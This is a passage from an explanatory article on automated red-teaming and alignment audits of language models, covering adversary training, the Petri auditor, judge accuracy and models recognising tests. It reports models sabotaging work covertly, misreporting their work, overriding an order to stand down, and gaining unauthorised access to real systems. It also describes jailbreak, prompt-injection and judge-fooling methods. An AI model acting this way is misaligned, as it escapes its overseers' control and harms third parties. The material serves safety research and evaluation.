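$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

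The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with $p_0$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood, so the penalty acts as a prior that favors realistic inputs. An input that the base model would almost never generate can still appear, but only if its score is high enough to make up for the low prior.

An invented example shows how much $\beta$ matters. Suppose the base model writes a plausible prompt with probability $10^{-3}$, and the judge gives the target's response a score of 0.2. The base model writes an odd prompt with probability $10^{-9}$, but the judge gives the target's response to it a score of 1.

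- At $\beta = 0.1$, the plausible prompt has a weight of $10^{-3} e^{2} \approx 7.4 \times 10^{-3}$ and the odd one $10^{-9} e^{10} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The plausible prompt wins by about 335 to 1.
- At $\beta = 0.04$, the weights are $10^{-3} e^{5} \approx 0.15$ and $10^{-9} e^{25} \approx 72$. The plausible prompt loses by about 485 to 1.

The balance tips at a $\beta$ of about 0.058. Developers have no theory for predicting that point for a real target, so they try several values and check the results.

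Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* that the formula has an exact interpretation when the reward is the log-probability that the target gives a particular response $y$, and $\beta = 1$. Then $\pi^*(x)$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, so it is the probability of the prompt given that the response occurred. The adversary would write each prompt as often as it would turn up if one sampled prompts from $p_0$ and kept only those that led to $y$, but without having to generate the rejected samples.

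The prior depends on the base model's training data, however. A model trained on web text assigns high probability to text that is common on the web, and a scanned invoice with the output of an accounting program may not be common there. The penalty therefore favours inputs that are plausible as text in general. It doesn't ensure that they match the deployment distribution, and it doesn't measure whether the target could recognise them as a test.

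### Collapse onto a few attacks

The penalty did not fully prevent repetition. At the setting that drew the most offensive replies, 78% of the questions from Perez and colleagues' adversary contained the word "invisible". Finding a second way to cause a failure does not in itself raise the expected score, and when $\beta$ is small, the adversary strongly favors prompts that score even slightly higher. At $\beta = 0.01$, a prompt that scores 0.95 is favored by about 150 to 1 over an equally plausible one that scores 0.90. Training makes this worse, because an adversary that mostly writes one kind of prompt rarely tries the others and so never learns that they would work. Ten thousand versions of one failure are little more useful for retraining the target than a few.

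At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured the collapse and tried several remedies in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. Their adversaries, about the size of GPT-3.5, attacked GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's moderation classifier classified the responses as safe or unsafe. The variety scores in the table below come from comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of each attack's content. Higher scores mean more variety.

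| Adversary | Attacks that succeeded | Variety of attacks | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Reward for differing from earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Assigned goals, trained on one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Assigned goals, trained on several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with a reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

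Their main remedy separates choosing a goal from finding an attack that achieves it. A language model first writes thousands of different goals, each with a yes-or-no question that a judge uses to check whether the target's response met the goal. The adversary then receives one goal at a time, along with a simple example attack, and earns part of its reward for staying close to the example. Because the examples differ, this reward pushes the adversary toward many different attacks.

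The attacks still followed the same template, even when their subjects differed. Beutel and colleagues therefore had the adversary make five successive attempts at each goal, showed it its earlier attempts, and rewarded it for differing from them. They measured the difference after removing the part of the embedding that encodes the goal, so that only a change of tactics counted. They also penalized length, because padding an attack with arbitrary text is an easy way to make it look new. They multiplied the rewards together, so that a low score on any one of them reduced the total.

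The gain is smaller than it appears in the table. When Beutel and colleagues counted only responses that met the assigned goal, success fell to 15% for the adversary trained on single attempts and 3% for those trained on several. The adversaries had mostly ignored their goals and pursued whatever set off the moderation classifier. The remedies worked better on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool output that the target reads. No general classifier can recognise success there, so the only test was a question specific to each goal. The trained adversaries succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for plain prompting, and their attacks were almost as varied.

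Variety is hard to measure. The adversary rewarded for attacks that differed from earlier batches scored four times as high on variety as plain reinforcement learning, but people still found its attacks fairly uniform.

### Investigators that work backwards

Li and colleagues start with a response they want to rule out and train an adversary, which they call an investigator, to write a prompt that leads to it. Training examples are easy to collect because they only need to run the target model on ordinary prompts and record its responses. They then train the investigator to produce each prompt from its response, using a million pairs in one experiment. After this stage, the investigator writes prompts on the right subject, but they don't reliably produce the desired response.

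In the next stage, the investigator writes several prompts for the same response and is trained to prefer, in each pair, the one that makes the response more probable. This again led to collapse, because some investigators learned mainly to tell the target to repeat the desired text. Li and colleagues then trained a new investigator with a penalty on prompts that the earlier ones would have written, and repeated this several times. The new investigators found other strategies, such as opening with a table of facts from which the desired text follows. On 50 harmful requests, the combined investigators succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as the single collapsed one, while the entropy of their prompts, a measure of how varied they are, rose from 0.30 to 2.08.

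All these rates are for the best of 25 attempts against a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The same kind of attack worked on 98% of the requests for a larger Llama model and 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much of the success on Claude seems to have come from the investigator's initial training data, which were logs of real conversations with chatbots and may contain attacks written by people. When Li and colleagues replaced the logs with synthetic conversations, success on Claude fell to zero.

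For behaviour that no fixed text captures, such as repeating a common misconception, Li and colleagues describe the behaviour in words and use a verifier model to check whether a response fits the description. Here the search first looks for a response that passes the verifier, then for a prompt that leads to that response. Searching for a prompt directly from the description worked much worse. The full method elicited 85% of the misconceptions on their list. However, one published example is a prompt written as a first-person vampire story. The target model continued the story, and they present the result as a hallucination that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The prompt is fluent and the response passed the verifier, but most readers would say the target had done what the prompt called for.

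### Audits over many turns

Li and colleagues' investigators each write a single prompt, and *There are Levels to It* (2025) notes that earlier red-teaming with reinforcement learning was also mostly limited to a single message. Many of the failures that concern alignment researchers need a longer interaction, because an agent must, for example, make a mistake before it can hide it.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, handles such cases by having the adversary, which it calls the auditor, simulate everything the target interacts with. A person supplies a *seed instruction*, usually a paragraph about what to investigate. The adversary uses it to invent a user, write the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and define tools for the target. The tools aren't real, so when the target calls one, the adversary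 writes the result.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the invoice-paying agent would conceal its own errors. The adversary tells the target that it pays bills for a furniture maker and gives it a payment tool. The target pays an invoice, and the adversary writes a bank confirmation showing that the same invoice had already been paid that morning. It then writes a message from the supervisor asking how the day went. If the target admits the double payment, the adversary can rewind the conversation and try again with a supervisor who has just complained about errors.

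Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, describes more than 170 seeds and a default limit of 30 turns. When the conversation ends, a judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as deception or flattery, citing the messages that support each score. Anthropic has used Petri to assess each of its models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the tool's results would not depend on any AI developer.

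This procedure doesn't train the adversary. Its skill comes from the language model playing the part, and the seeds determine where it searches. A new hypothesis therefore takes only minutes to set up, but the adversary will find a failure that no seed describes only by luck. Relying on seeds also makes absolute scores hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) cautions that these scores depend on how many seeds could bring out a behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". Comparisons between models on the same seeds are more reliable.

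The invented world can also produce behaviour that wouldn't occur elsewhere. In one set of Petri audits, the adversary placed evidence of wrongdoing among a fictional company's documents, and some models tried to report it to outsiders. They sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story pattern. To make scenarios less theatrical, Anthropic moved the *honeypots*, invented situations that offer the model an apparent chance to misbehave, to later and less prominent places. Some targets then overlooked them, which earns the same good score as declining to misbehave. Capable targets can also usually tell Petri's transcripts from real ones. When asked which of two transcripts was more realistic, Claude Opus 4.8 chose Petri's over a real one only 2% of the time.

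Some models refuse to act as adversaries. Beutel and colleagues started from a model without safety training because an ordinary one might refuse to attack. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditors asked to play a malicious user either refuse or fail to get the target to take harmful actions, which makes the target look safer than it is.

More computing power helps with rare failures. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The adversary received only a general description of each of four misaligned steps, invented its own scenarios, and eventually brought out all four. One step took far more attempts than the others and used most of the computing power. The attempts were independent, so if each succeeds with probability $p$, the search needs $1/p$ of them on average. A behaviour that appears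 in one audit in a thousand takes about 3,000 audits to find with 95% confidence. However, the descriptions of the steps came from a known incident, and computing power alone doesn't supply such a description for a failure that has yet to happen.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead gave the Petri adversary 235 turns per audit, which it spread over several branches by rolling back the conversation. On all three targets they tested, the worst branch scored higher for concerning behaviour than a normal audit did, partly because it was picked as the highest of several noisy scores. The adversary also followed its seed less closely in later branches, with ratings falling from above 0.85 on the first branch to around 0.5 or lower from the fourth.

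Researchers can test an adversary by planting failures in a model and seeing whether it finds them. Anthropic's *AuditBench* contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An auditing agent tried to find these behaviours with 13 sets of tools, and did best when a helper model generated varied prompts for the target. Tools that gave accurate evidence when used on their own often didn't help the agent, because it might not use them or might draw the wrong conclusion from their results.

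### How developers build and check judges

All these searches depend on a judge to identify failures. Developers either train a classifier on labelled examples or give a general language model written instructions. Perez and colleagues trained their own classifier because existing ones that used only the reply, without the preceding conversation, were inaccurate. Written instructions are more flexible. Beutel and colleagues could create a new judge for each goal by asking a language model one question and using the probability of "yes" as the score.

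Researchers check an automated judge by comparing its scores with people's. Ahlqvist and colleagues did this for the Petri dimension that records whether the target says it is being tested. From 352 transcripts, they took the 72 that at least one automated judge had flagged. One author rated 65 of them by hand and skipped the other seven, which were in languages the author could not assess.

The judges' rank correlation with the human ratings of awareness ranged from 0.16 for GPT-5.4, scoring all dimensions at once, to 0.82 for Claude Opus 5, scoring only awareness. When Opus 5 scored every dimension in a single call, its correlation fell to 0.76 and it underrated awareness by about one point out of ten. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore used separate calls for awareness and averaged the scores of two judges from different developers.

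This check has three limits. The rater read the judges' verdicts and justifications, with the judges' names hidden, before giving a rating, so the two sets of scores were not independent. The rater never saw transcripts that no judge had flagged, so the comparison can't reveal what every judge missed. The check also covered only awareness of being tested. No human checked the score for concerning behaviour, which comes closest to measuring whether the target behaved unacceptably.

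In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5's verdicts on behaviour with those of human raters. Fifty people rated transcripts from 50 scenarios, with five people rating each. The human and model scores correlated at 0.84, and the two agreed on pass, borderline or fail in 70% of cases. They agreed much less on which of the specific signs of failure listed for each scenario had occurred, with an F1 score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of only 0.11. That may be tolerable for ranking models, but it matters more for retraining, because whoever writes the corrected response has to know what was wrong with the original.

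Reports of judges' accuracy differ widely. In *EvilGenie* (2025), which tests whether coding agents cheat on programming problems, GPT-5 as a judge made one false accusation on the unambiguous problems and missed no cheating that the researchers knew of. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 samples with human-verified labels and found that language-model judges did only slightly better than chance on the outputs of adversarial attacks. These results are compatible because cheating on a short programming problem leaves clear evidence, though many of the judges in *EvilGenie* were wrong on a problem with a faulty test case. Adversarial attacks produce odd, half-compliant outputs unlike those on which people usually validate judges, and an adversary selects for outputs that the judge scores highly.

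### When the adversary exploits the judge's mistakes

Even without such selection, when failures are rare enough, most of the responses a judge flags are false alarms. Suppose one response in 10,000 is truly unacceptable, and the judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million responses, it flags 90 real failures and about 10,000 acceptable responses.

An adversary trained on the judge's score amplifies the judge's mistakes, because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ depends on the score and not on whether the target actually failed. If the judge wrongly gives a harmless exchange 0.9 and gives a real failure 0.6, the adversary will produce the harmless one about 20 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$, and about 1,800 times as often at $\beta = 0.04$, assuming both prompts are equally plausible. Beutel and colleagues describe this risk in their own work, where an adversary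 can appear successful by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target. The penalty that keeps inputs plausible does not prevent this, since plausible prompts can also mislead a judge.

Li and colleagues rewarded prompts that got the target to begin its response by agreeing to a harmful request. Because a target can agree and then write nothing harmful, they added a second judge to check the content of the response. Requiring an adversary to satisfy two judges helps as long as the judges make different mistakes.

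*ARES* (2026) uses several safeguards in a system that finds a target's failures and then repairs it. A second language model agreed with the original judge on 97% to 98% of labels. Three security researchers examined 100 of the discoveries and were unanimous on every case the judge had scored as a plain refusal. But refusals are the easiest cases, and two language models can agree because they make the same mistakes. The more useful safeguard is to use the judge only in the search and repair the target with a separate reward signal, so the target isn't trained directly to score well with the judge that found its failures.

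Separating the two does not help when the judge passes an unacceptable response. The adversary gets no reward for that response, searches elsewhere, and never adds the input to the training data. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold at which the judge flags a response, so that it misses fewer failures, and having other classifiers or people filter out the extra false alarms.

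## Whether generated scenarios pass for real use

A judge can establish that a target misbehaved in a generated scenario, but not that it would have done the same in real use, because a target that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Since 2025, researchers have examined BlueDot's assumption about realistic inputs by asking models to tell generated transcripts from real ones. Two of the strongest models in these experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, pick out the generated transcript more than 90% of the time, even when the adversary uses a lot of extra computation to hide the signs that it was generated.

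### What a long task requires of the adversary

In the image experiments, the adversary had to produce a single picture. When the target is an agent, it chooses at each step what to look at next, so the adversary has to invent an environment that stays consistent wherever the agent looks. If the invoice-paying agent lists the files in a folder, the adversary has to invent their names, sizes and dates. If the agent opens one of them, the contents have to fit the date, the supplier's earlier invoices and the balance the bank reported ten steps ago. Tool replies have to look like a program's output, including the irrelevant lines that real programs print. A real company's folders also contain years of abandoned drafts and inconsistent spellings.

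The longer a simulated scenario runs, the more likely it is to contain a detail that gives it away. If each reply has a 2% chance of containing such a detail, independently of the others, a scenario with $n$ replies contains none with probability $0.98^n$, which is 55% for 30 replies and 0.2% for 300. Assuming independence probably makes these figures too high, since each new reply has to agree with all the earlier ones. The stakes can also give a test away, because an adversary testing for sabotage has to offer a chance to commit it, and such chances are rare in ordinary work.

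Petri's default limit of 30 turns makes an audit short compared with the work that models can now do. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning that they succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. The tasks mostly involve software, and METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the skilled person is new to the project, like a newly hired contractor.

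The models' running times show a similar contrast, although they are measured in hours rather than turns. In four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A 30-turn audit can reach a failure that appears only late in such a task if the adversary invents everything that came before. For example, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro two months of fictional project history, partly as chat logs that it read before acting. A long history makes the situation more detailed, which also gives the target more to check.

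### Three ways to measure recognition

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is *stated suspicion*, meaning how often the target model mentions, in its reasoning or its replies, that it may be in a test. This gives a lower bound, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK government's AI Security Institute that show how misleading the measure can be. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

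In a *forced comparison*, a model ranks one generated and one real transcript by realism. The model is usually another copy of the target. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which it ranks the generated transcript as more realistic, and 50% would mean that it can't tell the two apart. Forced comparison comes closer to an upper bound on the target's ability to recognize tests, because a model that can't identify the test when it knows that one of the two transcripts is a test probably won't notice one unprompted.

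An older version of this measurement shows the model one transcript at a time. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested nine leading models this way on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks. On its own newer collection of 746 transcripts, twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports evaluation awareness beyond the leading commercial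 systems, in a study of 37 open models.

If a model ranks pairs by a single internal score for how test-like each transcript looks, the win rate $w$ is one minus the AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to a win rate of 11%. The relation is only approximate in practice, because a model's rankings are sometimes circular, as Ahlqvist and colleagues found.

The win rate also limits how far test results can mislead. Take generated and real transcripts of the same kinds of task, and let $t$ and $f$ be the shares of each that contain unacceptable behaviour. A comparing model could use this difference alone. When exactly one transcript in a pair contains unacceptable behaviour, it assigns that transcript to the group where such behaviour is more common, and otherwise it guesses. It is then right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|t-f|$. The best possible comparing model does at least as well,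 and its success rate is $1-w$, so

$$|t-f| \;\le\; 1-2w$$

At a win rate of 26%, the rate of unacceptable behaviour in real use could differ from the rate in tests by up to 48 percentage points. At 2%, it could differ by up to 96 points, so the test results provide almost no guarantee about real use. The actual difference may be far smaller, because a model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in it.

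The limit holds only if the comparing model uses every available clue, and there are reasons to doubt that. *EvalDetectBench* found that using a fixed set of questions, rather than questions chosen for each model, lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Finally, a finished transcript contains only what the target happened to look at, but a target could run commands to check whether its surroundings are real.

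The third measure uses *probes* to look for recognition in the target's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations and scored new inputs along the resulting direction. In all six open models they tested, the probe at the best layer separated benchmark questions from real user requests with an AUROC above 0.7. But the scores barely tracked the models' stated suspicion, with a rank correlation that never exceeded 0.19. In four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well. The models may have recognised tests without mentioning them, or the probe may have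 picked up some other difference between benchmark questions and user requests.

Researchers can't tell these explanations apart without knowing which inputs a model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it classified its input as a test, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. None of the ten probes and two other families of methods they tried could reliably predict the sign from earlier activations, even though the model relied on conspicuous cues, which should have made prediction easier. When its system prompt identified it as a model that uses the sign, the sign appeared in nearly every reply to questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam. It almost never appeared in agentic safety scenarios, which alignment researchers care about most. For now, a probe score gives neither an upper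 nor a lower bound on test recognition.

### Ordinary tasks and high-stakes ones

A model can recognise a generated scenario from its surroundings, such as an implausible tool reply, or from the task itself. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated these two cues. They collected records of the institute's staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and summarised each session. A Petri adversary then simulated the same tasks, using a system prompt and tools modelled on Claude Code's own. Because the tasks matched, models could recognise the simulation only from its surroundings. Most of the models did worse than chance at identifying it, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

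The same set-up did not disguise tests for sabotage, in which the adversary asked the target to help with safety research that the target might be inclined to undermine. Every model could tell the resulting transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. With reasoning switched on, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases across the test scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%.

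Even on ordinary tasks, the encouraging result may not carry over to later models. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the adversary recreate 50 real Claude Code sessions from the user's first message and compared each recreation with the original. Even with the better of their two methods for improving realism, the win rate stayed below 20% on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The experiments used different sessions, prompts and simulation software, so newer models' better ability to recognize simulations may explain only part of the gap. Which model wrote the transcripts also matters. *EvalDetectBench* found that models of every family rated conversations with Claude as closer to real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. In the study by Souly and colleagues, all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, but each model judged simulations of its own work, which could have affected the results.

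Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the adversary a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. To see whether Sonnet 4.5 would cheat, they asked it to fix a bug without changing the test files, one of which contained a check that no correct code could pass. A model then compared each audit with a real transcript and picked the more realistic one. The audits' win rate was 4.6% with ordinary Petri, and the library raised it to 32.8%.

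The comparing model's reasoning showed which clues it had used. When audits used real materials, it cited an audit being "too clean" much less often, and it cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the richer environment was harder for the adversary to keep track of.

Real materials helped much less when the task itself looked suspicious. In one scenario, the target learned that a new version would replace it and could prevent its shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero with the library alone, rose to 15.0% when Kissane and colleagues rewrote the scenario to make it more detailed and plausible, and reached 19.3% with both. They also found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently ranked real conversations containing harmful requests as less realistic than real coding sessions. It also sometimes confidently rated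 real coding sessions as tests.

Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task doesn't necessarily invalidate a test. If the same task came up in real use, the target would be equally suspicious and should behave the same way. The invoice-paying agent might doubt that any company would leave an account unaudited, but it would have the same doubt at a company that really had left one unaudited. To check this, researchers would have to compare the generated scenario with real cases that are equally strange, and they have few of those. A low win rate against routine coding sessions doesn't show how much of the suspicion would disappear in such a comparison.

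### Using the target to improve its own test

Ahlqvist and colleagues used the target's skill at spotting tests to improve the tests. In their method, *critique refinement*, the adversary first drafts each move, such as a bank's confirmation of a payment. A copy of the target reads the draft along with the conversation so far and explains what makes it look like a test. The adversary revises the draft, another copy of the target picks the version that seems closer to real use, and the process repeats. In the main experiment, four drafts went through two rounds each, and the four resulting versions then competed in a knockout to decide which one the target under test would see.

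A second method, DISH, runs the target inside the software that real coding agents use, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. DISH intercepts the traffic between that software and the model, so the adversary still controls what the target sees.

The table gives realism win rates from the two experiments. The general audits used 149 scenario descriptions, and the coding audits used 12 descriptions and 12 rewordings of them. The real transcripts used for comparison were chatbot conversations and coding sessions.

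| Target | General audits, Petri alone | With critique refinement | Coding audits, Petri alone | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Every target's win rate rose, but none came near 50%. DISH's gains were statistically significant only on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In the coding audits, combining DISH with four rounds of refinement gave the highest win rate on every target, including 9% on GPT-5.5. In the recreations of real coding sessions, the combination did not consistently outperform the better of the two methods alone.

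Adding rounds of criticism helped more than adding drafts. On Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing among up to eight drafts without criticism barely changed it. The adversary can fix a flaw once a critic points it out, but a new draft may well contain the same flaw.

Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios for all the targets in the table, so some of the low figures may reflect a weak adversary. In a variant of the experiment, the stronger Opus 4.7 was the adversary and went through eleven rounds of refinement. Its win rate against Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, rose from 66% to 83%, which means Haiku usually took the generated transcript for the real one. The win rate rose from 12% to 35% against Sonnet 4.6, and from 3% to 11% against Opus 4.7 itself.

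One would expect these results given the generator-discriminator gap. An adversary much more capable than its target can deceive it, but an equally capable one mostly can't, even with the target's own advice. A developer testing its strongest model has no stronger model to use as the adversary.

With the same variant, Opus 4.7's stated suspicion score fell from 19% to under 1%, but the model still identified the generated transcript 89% of the time. A developer who tracked only stated suspicion would have wrongly concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

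Critique refinement also gives the target some control over its own test. A target that misbehaves in certain scenarios could use its critiques to steer the adversary away from them while appearing to give advice on style. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this in the models' reasoning and expect such collusion to be detectable at current and near-future capability levels.

### What realism costs the search

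Making a scenario more realistic tends to make it serve its purpose less well, because the easiest way to make a sabotage test look like ordinary work is to remove the opportunity for sabotage. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score how closely each audit followed the intended test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell modestly for most targets, but for GPT-5.5 it fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

To find out why, they replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, on ten scenarios that were especially prone to drift. The audits returned to their purpose only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. About 9% of GPT-5.5's criticisms mentioned the specific aim of the test, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. The win rate also rose on scenarios where the audit stayed close to its purpose, so drift does not explain the gains in realism.

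They also compared critique refinement with the 235-turn audits, which cost a similar amount. The long audits found worse behaviour, but in less realistic scenarios. On Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch of each long audit had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement. On Opus 4.8, the long audits reached 1.6%, no better than ordinary Petri, while critique refinement reached 5.9%. They chose the most realistic branch using one set of real transcripts and scored it on another. Using the same transcripts for both would have inflated the Sonnet 4.6 figure from 18% to 26%, because some branches win by luck.

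Part of the longer search's advantage came from branches that no longer ran the intended test. Excluding those branches for Sonnet 4.6 left a worst branch that scored 0.36 for concerning behaviour, compared with 0.35 for critique refinement. For that target, at least, realism barely reduced the severity of the behaviour the search found.

The realistic audits also exposed different failures. In ordinary audits, the adversary tended to announce a harmful purpose, and Sonnet 4.6 refused immediately and kept refusing. In the realistic versions, the harmful element was part of routine work for a plausible employer or customer, and the number of audits in which Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with something it shouldn't have rose from 4 to 19. Opus 4.8 more often misreported its own work over long tasks. In one case, it told a director that a notice had gone to two people, although it had no email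 tool and had only written a file.

GPT-5.5 moved in the opposite direction. Its concerning behaviour in ordinary audits was mostly drastic action that nobody had asked for, and the number of audits with clear cases of this fell from 13 to 5. In one scenario, it monitored emissions at a power station. In the ordinary audit, it found falsified figures, alerted the regulator, and later overrode an order to stand down. In the refined version, nobody ordered it to stand down and the plant manager remained reachable, so GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the decision to management. The improvement reflects a milder situation, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-5.5 would act in the harsher one.

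### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Low win rates matter most if recognising a test makes a target behave better, and there is some direct evidence that it can. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress stated awareness of being tested, the model took misaligned actions more often in some honeypots. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that concerning behaviour rose on three of their four main targets as the audits became more realistic, and they suggest that ordinary audits may underestimate some models' misaligned tendencies. But critique refinement also changes what the adversary asks for, so the rise can't be attributed to reduced awareness alone.

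Other experiments found little effect. In the audits by Kissane and colleagues, the win rate rose sevenfold without a significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, where the gap is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it believes it is observed and when it believes it is not. Lynch and colleagues ran a sabotage scenario 20 times with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not, a difference far too small to be meaningful with only 20 runs.

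A third possibility is that recognising a test makes models behave worse. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, propose that some models misbehave in tests because they respond to cues about what safety researchers hope to find. Models told in their instructions that they were in real use still classified the interaction as a test 15% to 55% of the time, and text written in a researcher's style raised that rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. Baek and colleagues argue that if suspicion led models to hide bad behaviour, these models should have behaved well, but they still misbehaved. The researchers acknowledge that this argument assumes a scheming model always acts on its suspicion.

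A model might also misbehave in a simulation simply because nothing there has real consequences. In line with this, Ahlqvist and colleagues report that Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) reduced measured sabotage by Google's Gemini agents to near zero by using more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave. They tested the agents with Gram, a tool similar to Petri.

For adversarial training, the errors are not equally harmful. Tests that exaggerate bad behaviour lead developers to train away failures that would rarely occur, while tests that conceal it leave failures in the model. Ahlqvist and colleagues remark that current models "rarely appear to game the evaluations", so developers who want to find as much misbehaviour as possible should use extra computation for longer searches. They recommend critique refinement to anyone worried that models do game tests. The word "appear"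 matters because a model that games tests successfully looks the same as one that behaves well.

The experiments that found no effect also don't rule out the kind of model Christiano described, which misbehaves only when it is sure that it isn't in training. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% confident about its situation. Raising the win rate from 5% to 33% would rarely make such a model that confident.

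### Real systems mistaken for simulations

Models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models doing cybersecurity exercises gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to believe everything they attacked was part of the exercise, but later concluded that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs. Claude Mythos 5, whose conduct Anthropic judged the most worrying, repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same tool outputs one at a time, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system. Anthropic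 also reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the system was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Two other models reached the same outcome through different reasoning. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but continued in most reruns. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

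The surroundings in these incidents were real, but two of the models still reasoned as though they were in a simulation. A target's beliefs depend on its instructions, and apparently also on which belief lets it finish the task. Stated suspicion therefore has a second weakness as a measure. A model can claim to be in a test despite good evidence that it isn't, so its statements don't always reveal what it has recognised.

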